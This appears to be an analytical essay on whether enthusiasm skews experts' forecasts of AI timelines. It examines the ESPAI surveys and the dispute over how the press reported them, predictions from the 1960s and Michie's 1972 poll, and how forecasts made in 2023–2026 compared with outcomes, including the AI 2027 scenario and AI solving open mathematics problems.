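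The organizers could test the effect of the links by leaving them out of half the invitations. They ran a similar test in 2022, sending invitations with different logos and affiliations, and found no systematic difference in response rates. With as many HLMI answers as in 2023 and a standard deviation of 20 years, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.7 years. It could rule out a large effect but could not detect one of three months.

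### The dispute over how the press reported the survey

When the results of the 2023 survey came out in January 2024, most of the headlines that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes were about danger rather than timelines. They reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a question that also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the headlines left out. AI Impacts accepts that shortening this to a risk of extinction can mislead.

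Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who fear AI, and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders concerned about existential risk.

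Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey ought to ask whether AI researchers share this concern. AI Impacts says that it has easily found funding for such work, that it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. It also notes that people who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median risk of 5%. This is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the figure, but weaker evidence that respondents reached it independently, since people who have barely considered a question are the most likely to borrow an answer or be influenced by the question's wording.

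For timelines, the more important complaint is that people like Dietterich dropped out. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. If they had all expected HLMI 20 years later than the rest, including them would have moved an average date of 2047 to about 2050. Researchers who never opened the survey could make a larger difference, but there is little sign that many stayed away because of their opinions. In 2024 the organizers invited people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

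Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation to the survey because she seldom answers requests from strangers. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people with less email and people eager to be heard. Highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but respondents' time in the field had no clear link to the dates they forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

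The dispute also suggests that publicity about the survey may have spread its risk estimates more than its dates. Scientific American discusses the 5% figure at length but does not mention the 2047 date. A researcher who knew the survey only from such coverage would have learned that colleagues were worried, but not when they expected HLMI to arrive.

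## How forecasts turned out in periods of high and low enthusiasm

If public enthusiasm leads researchers to predict dates that are too early, forecasts made when enthusiasm was high should have come true late or not at all, and forecasts made when it was low should have been more accurate. We can test this only roughly, because HLMI has not arrived and researchers published few dates when enthusiasm was low. But the predicted dates for many smaller milestones have now passed.

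### Bold predictions in the early years

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network funded by the US Navy, to reporters in Washington. After about fifty attempts, the program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a later version to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be aware that it existed.

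Researchers can also influence the press. Some of the excitement about the perceptron came from Rosenblatt himself, who told reporters that it would be the first machine to think like a human brain. But in his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, he complained about the press coverage and presented perceptrons mainly as models for studying the brain.

Other pioneers attached dates to their predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any human to around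 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

All of these dates were too early, but the press may not have been the reason. Some pioneers believed that a program that could master chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some expected to learn within a few years how people think. Either belief would have led researchers to the same mistake even without press coverage.

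Some famous quotations are also less bold than they sound. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. HLMI requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people, so Simon was predicting something less than HLMI.

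The most extreme quotation may be false. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he denied having said it. A researcher who had worked closely with the reporter said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The press may have misreported Minsky's beliefs without changing them.

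### What computer scientists said in 1972

The only known survey from the period suggests that the field was more cautious. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They were asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the counts of their answers, which add up to 63.

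| Years until human-level AI | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

If the answers are read literally, 46 of the 63 respondents (73%) put human-level AI at least 50 years away. Muehlhauser reads the "50" row as covering everyone who expected it in 20 to 50 years, which leaves only 26 who thought it would take longer. On either reading, just 17 expected it within 20 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer was further away than in almost any later survey. ESPAI respondents in 2023, for example, put HLMI 24 years away.

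The median answer of 50 years pointed to 2022, which was only a few years off if today's systems count as human-level. If they don't, the 37 people who chose 50 years or less were too early. Either way, the group looks less overoptimistic than the quotations from the 1960s suggest.

The 1972 poll cannot show what the field believed when Simon and Minsky made their predictions. By then researchers had seen more than a decade of slow progress, and a critical report in 1966 had led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. Many respondents might have given much earlier dates if asked in 1960.

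It is also unclear how the organizers chose the respondents. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes them as participants in a London lecture series, but Michie mentions the lectures only as the basis of his article. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is uncertain whether Michie ran the poll.

### Why early dates get into print

Published predictions are a biased sample of what researchers believe. Suppose only the 17 people in Michie's poll who expected human-level AI within 20 years had written articles about it. A historian reading those articles would conclude that the field expected human-level AI by 1992.

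AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to expect this kind of bias. People are more likely to state a view they think others don't share, which favors both very early and very late dates. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer more alarming books. An author writing about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may leave it out if they expect it in 2080.

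The people who collect predictions can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitch Kapor bet that none would. One database recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated very roughly that these biases make the median published date less than a decade too early. The effect on the median is modest, but people usually remember the extreme quotations.

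A collection of predictions can also be less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012 (23). The contractors who compiled the list worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. People from the machine learning community might have collected quite different forecasts.

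Such collections supported the once widely repeated claim that experts' predicted dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported this in *How We're Predicting AI*, after analyzing 95 predictions. Both groups most often placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future. If experts and the public did give the same dates, that would suggest experts had no special knowledge and perhaps got their timelines from the same places as everyone else.

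The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to the false conclusion. The correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than others, but it does not show that they know more.

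A later survey by Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, did find a difference between experts and non-experts. Two groups of experts in AI and robotics gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for an even chance of HLMI, while non-experts gave 2039. The non-experts had just read an online article about a program that beat professional poker players, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. The experts clearly had not absorbed the same expectations, though it is too early to say whose dates will prove more accurate.

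### Silence after the funding cuts

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical review of AI research, and the British government used it to justify ending support at all but two universities. The US military's research agency also reduced its AI funding around this time. Researchers had reason to avoid talking about human-level AI, since they could lose more funding and respect if another promise failed.

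Michie's respondents were already cautious when they gave their forecasts, which was before Lighthill's review appeared, since Michie's article lists the review as not yet published. Slow progress alone may have made them cautious, without the funding cuts.

After the cuts, public predictions nearly disappeared. The collection Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

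This silence continued even when AI became fashionable again. In the early 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers responded with warnings. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott said that expectations might be too high and that the field should discipline itself to avoid an "AI winter". Researchers who remembered the 1960s seem to have become more guarded as public enthusiasm grew, whereas they would have become more optimistic if they had simply absorbed it.

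Fear of losing money can also lead researchers to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A shortage of money can encourage bold promises from researchers who still hope to win funding, while making those who have just been punished for promising too much more cautious.

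Researchers' silence is also poor evidence of what they believed. Someone who expected human-level AI by 2000 and someone who expected it in 2200 could both have avoided the subject in 1980. Without a survey, nobody can tell whether the cuts made researchers expect human-level AI later or only made them less willing to share their forecasts.

Some researchers avoided the problem by giving very wide ranges. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, said that human-level AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years". This fits a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on nuclear missile guidance. The people who built the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and were less certain about the systems than the officials who relied on them. Opponents of the program were also uncertain, and MacKenzie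 called the officials' lower uncertainty the "certainty trough".

In AI, the people one step removed from the research might include executives, investors and journalists. Researchers who take their dates from these people will sound more certain than their own knowledge justifies. But a person can be certain without expecting an early date, and a confident outsider can be right. Recent forecasts allow a comparison between researchers and company leaders.

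### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Todd found that skilled forecasters, AI experts and the public mostly underestimated AI progress in their forecasts from 2025 and 2026, when public attention to AI was very high. If enthusiasm were the main source of error, these forecasts should have been too optimistic. Many of his examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. The table shows several forecasts that actual results had exceeded by October 2026.

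| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
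| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both test scores, so the typical forecasts underestimated them by even more. Company leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

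Some of Todd's scoring choices make underestimates easier to find than overestimates. He published in October 2026, when many of the deadlines were still two months away. A forecast of 32% was already wrong if AI had reached 94%, but a forecast that looked too high could still come true. His own forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be an example. He also did not use a formal scoring rule for all groups, and the leaders' statements were not answers to a common set of questions.

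Forecasters' accuracy also depended on the question. People underestimated how quickly AI's abilities and sales would grow, but most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

A different group did better on similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. Their forecasts were too low for computer use (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and hacking (by 20 percentage points), and too high for fixing software bugs (88%, against a result of 81%). This group was sometimes too cautious, but less consistently than the forecasters Todd describes.

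Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Other forecasters may have made the same error for the same reason, without being influenced by the press.

### A scenario that was too fast

The forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, were much bolder than those of the experts on the panel. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's forecasts for 2025 by estimating how fast events had moved relative to it. For example, in the scenario, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. The actual rise took about six months, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

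Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was estimated in February 2026 at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July. The scenario was too fast, but not by a large factor, since something it placed a year away would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on the bug-fixing test in mid-2025 was only 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario.

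Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the grade also depends on some debatable choices. They got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, though they think that is a worse measure. The length of tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error.

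Todd adds that AI 2027 described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Such a scenario will therefore probably predict events somewhat too early, even if its authors' beliefs are well calibrated.

The scenario predicted events too early, as one would expect if its authors had been influenced by the mood in their community. Todd still rates it as one of the most accurate forecasts.

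### What ESPAI respondents expected from mathematics

The 2023 ESPAI included forecasts for 39 tasks, some of which AI has since done. A fair check of these forecasts has to use the survey's exact wording, under which a task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, get AI to do it within a year. A task that AI first performs in September 2026 may therefore have been feasible a year earlier.

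The clearest result is for a mathematics task, which was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected AI to do this in 27 years, in 2050. That was three years after their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Todd reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

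In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The verdict on the forecast would be the same without that result, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

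The task requires AI to solve a problem without human input. A mathematician who hands an AI a list of problems and waits for a proof has met this condition, but one who suggests which methods to try has not. A mathematician partly guided the AI in at least one of the famous proofs of 2026, so a strict judge would not count that proof. But AI needs to solve only one problem alone, and with hundreds of solutions, it would be surprising if none qualified. Even if a strict judge did not count the task as done until 2030, the 2023 forecast would still be 20 years too late.

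A second task, which is harder to judge, requires AI to come up with theorems that top journals would publish and to prove them "routinely and autonomously." VentureBeat gives the forecast as 22 years, or 2045. This forecast also looks far too late, but the open problems that AI solved in 2026 do not settle it, because mathematicians had already posed them.

About 250 researchers answered each task question in 2023. If their errors had been independent, with no overall bias toward early or late dates, the average would have been only about three years off, even with typical errors of 50 years. The forecast for the unsolved problem was 24 years too late, so nearly all of its error was shared across the group. The shared error may have been nobody's fault, since respondents had seen little sign in 2023 of what AI would do in mathematics.

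The evidence on earlier forecasts is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's milestones with what AI could do about six years later and judged the researchers to have been "just right" overall. Later ESPAI respondents seem to have disagreed. Grace and colleagues compared these respondents' dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. The newer dates are also only opinions, though, and could be the ones that were wrong.

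The 2016 respondents' forecast for truck driving may prove too early. Combined, their answers gave it an even chance of being automatable by 2027, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected it to take longer. The forecasts are only about what is feasible, so the fact that humans still drive trucks doesn't show that the 2016 forecast was wrong.

### What the direction of an error can reveal

Forecasts made during periods of high enthusiasm have been wrong in both directions. The AI pioneers of the 1960s predicted too much too soon, and so did AI 2027. Researchers who forecast AI's progress in mathematics in 2023 and 2024 predicted far too little, even though AI was constantly in the news. This is evidence against simply adding years to every forecast made during a boom.

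Whether a forecast was too early or too late doesn't show which way other people influenced it, so the recent enthusiasm could have affected forecasts that still turned out too late. Suppose that, without any press coverage, researchers in 2023 would have expected AI to solve a famous problem in 2060, and that the coverage moved their date to 2050. The true date was 2026, so the coverage made the forecast ten years more accurate, but it still looks too cautious. Similarly, the pioneers' dates could have been too early for purely technical reasons, even if skeptical colleagues or critics had made them a little later.

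Comparing forecasts for different subjects at the same time would be more informative. In 2016 self-driving vehicles were constantly in the news, and researchers' forecast date for automating truck driving may prove too early. In 2023 the news was mostly about chatbots, and researchers' dates for mathematics were much too late. This pattern fits the idea that publicity makes researchers optimistic about whatever the press is covering. But two examples chosen after the fact are weak evidence, and driving may simply be harder to automate than it looked, while mathematics was easier.

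As the forecast dates for more of ESPAI's 39 tasks arrive, someone could test this properly by counting news stories about each task in the year before the survey, then checking whether the tasks with the most coverage had the earliest forecasts relative to when AI actually achieved them. With 39 independent tasks, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.44. The test would be weaker in practice because a single advance in language models can make ten of the tasks feasible at once.
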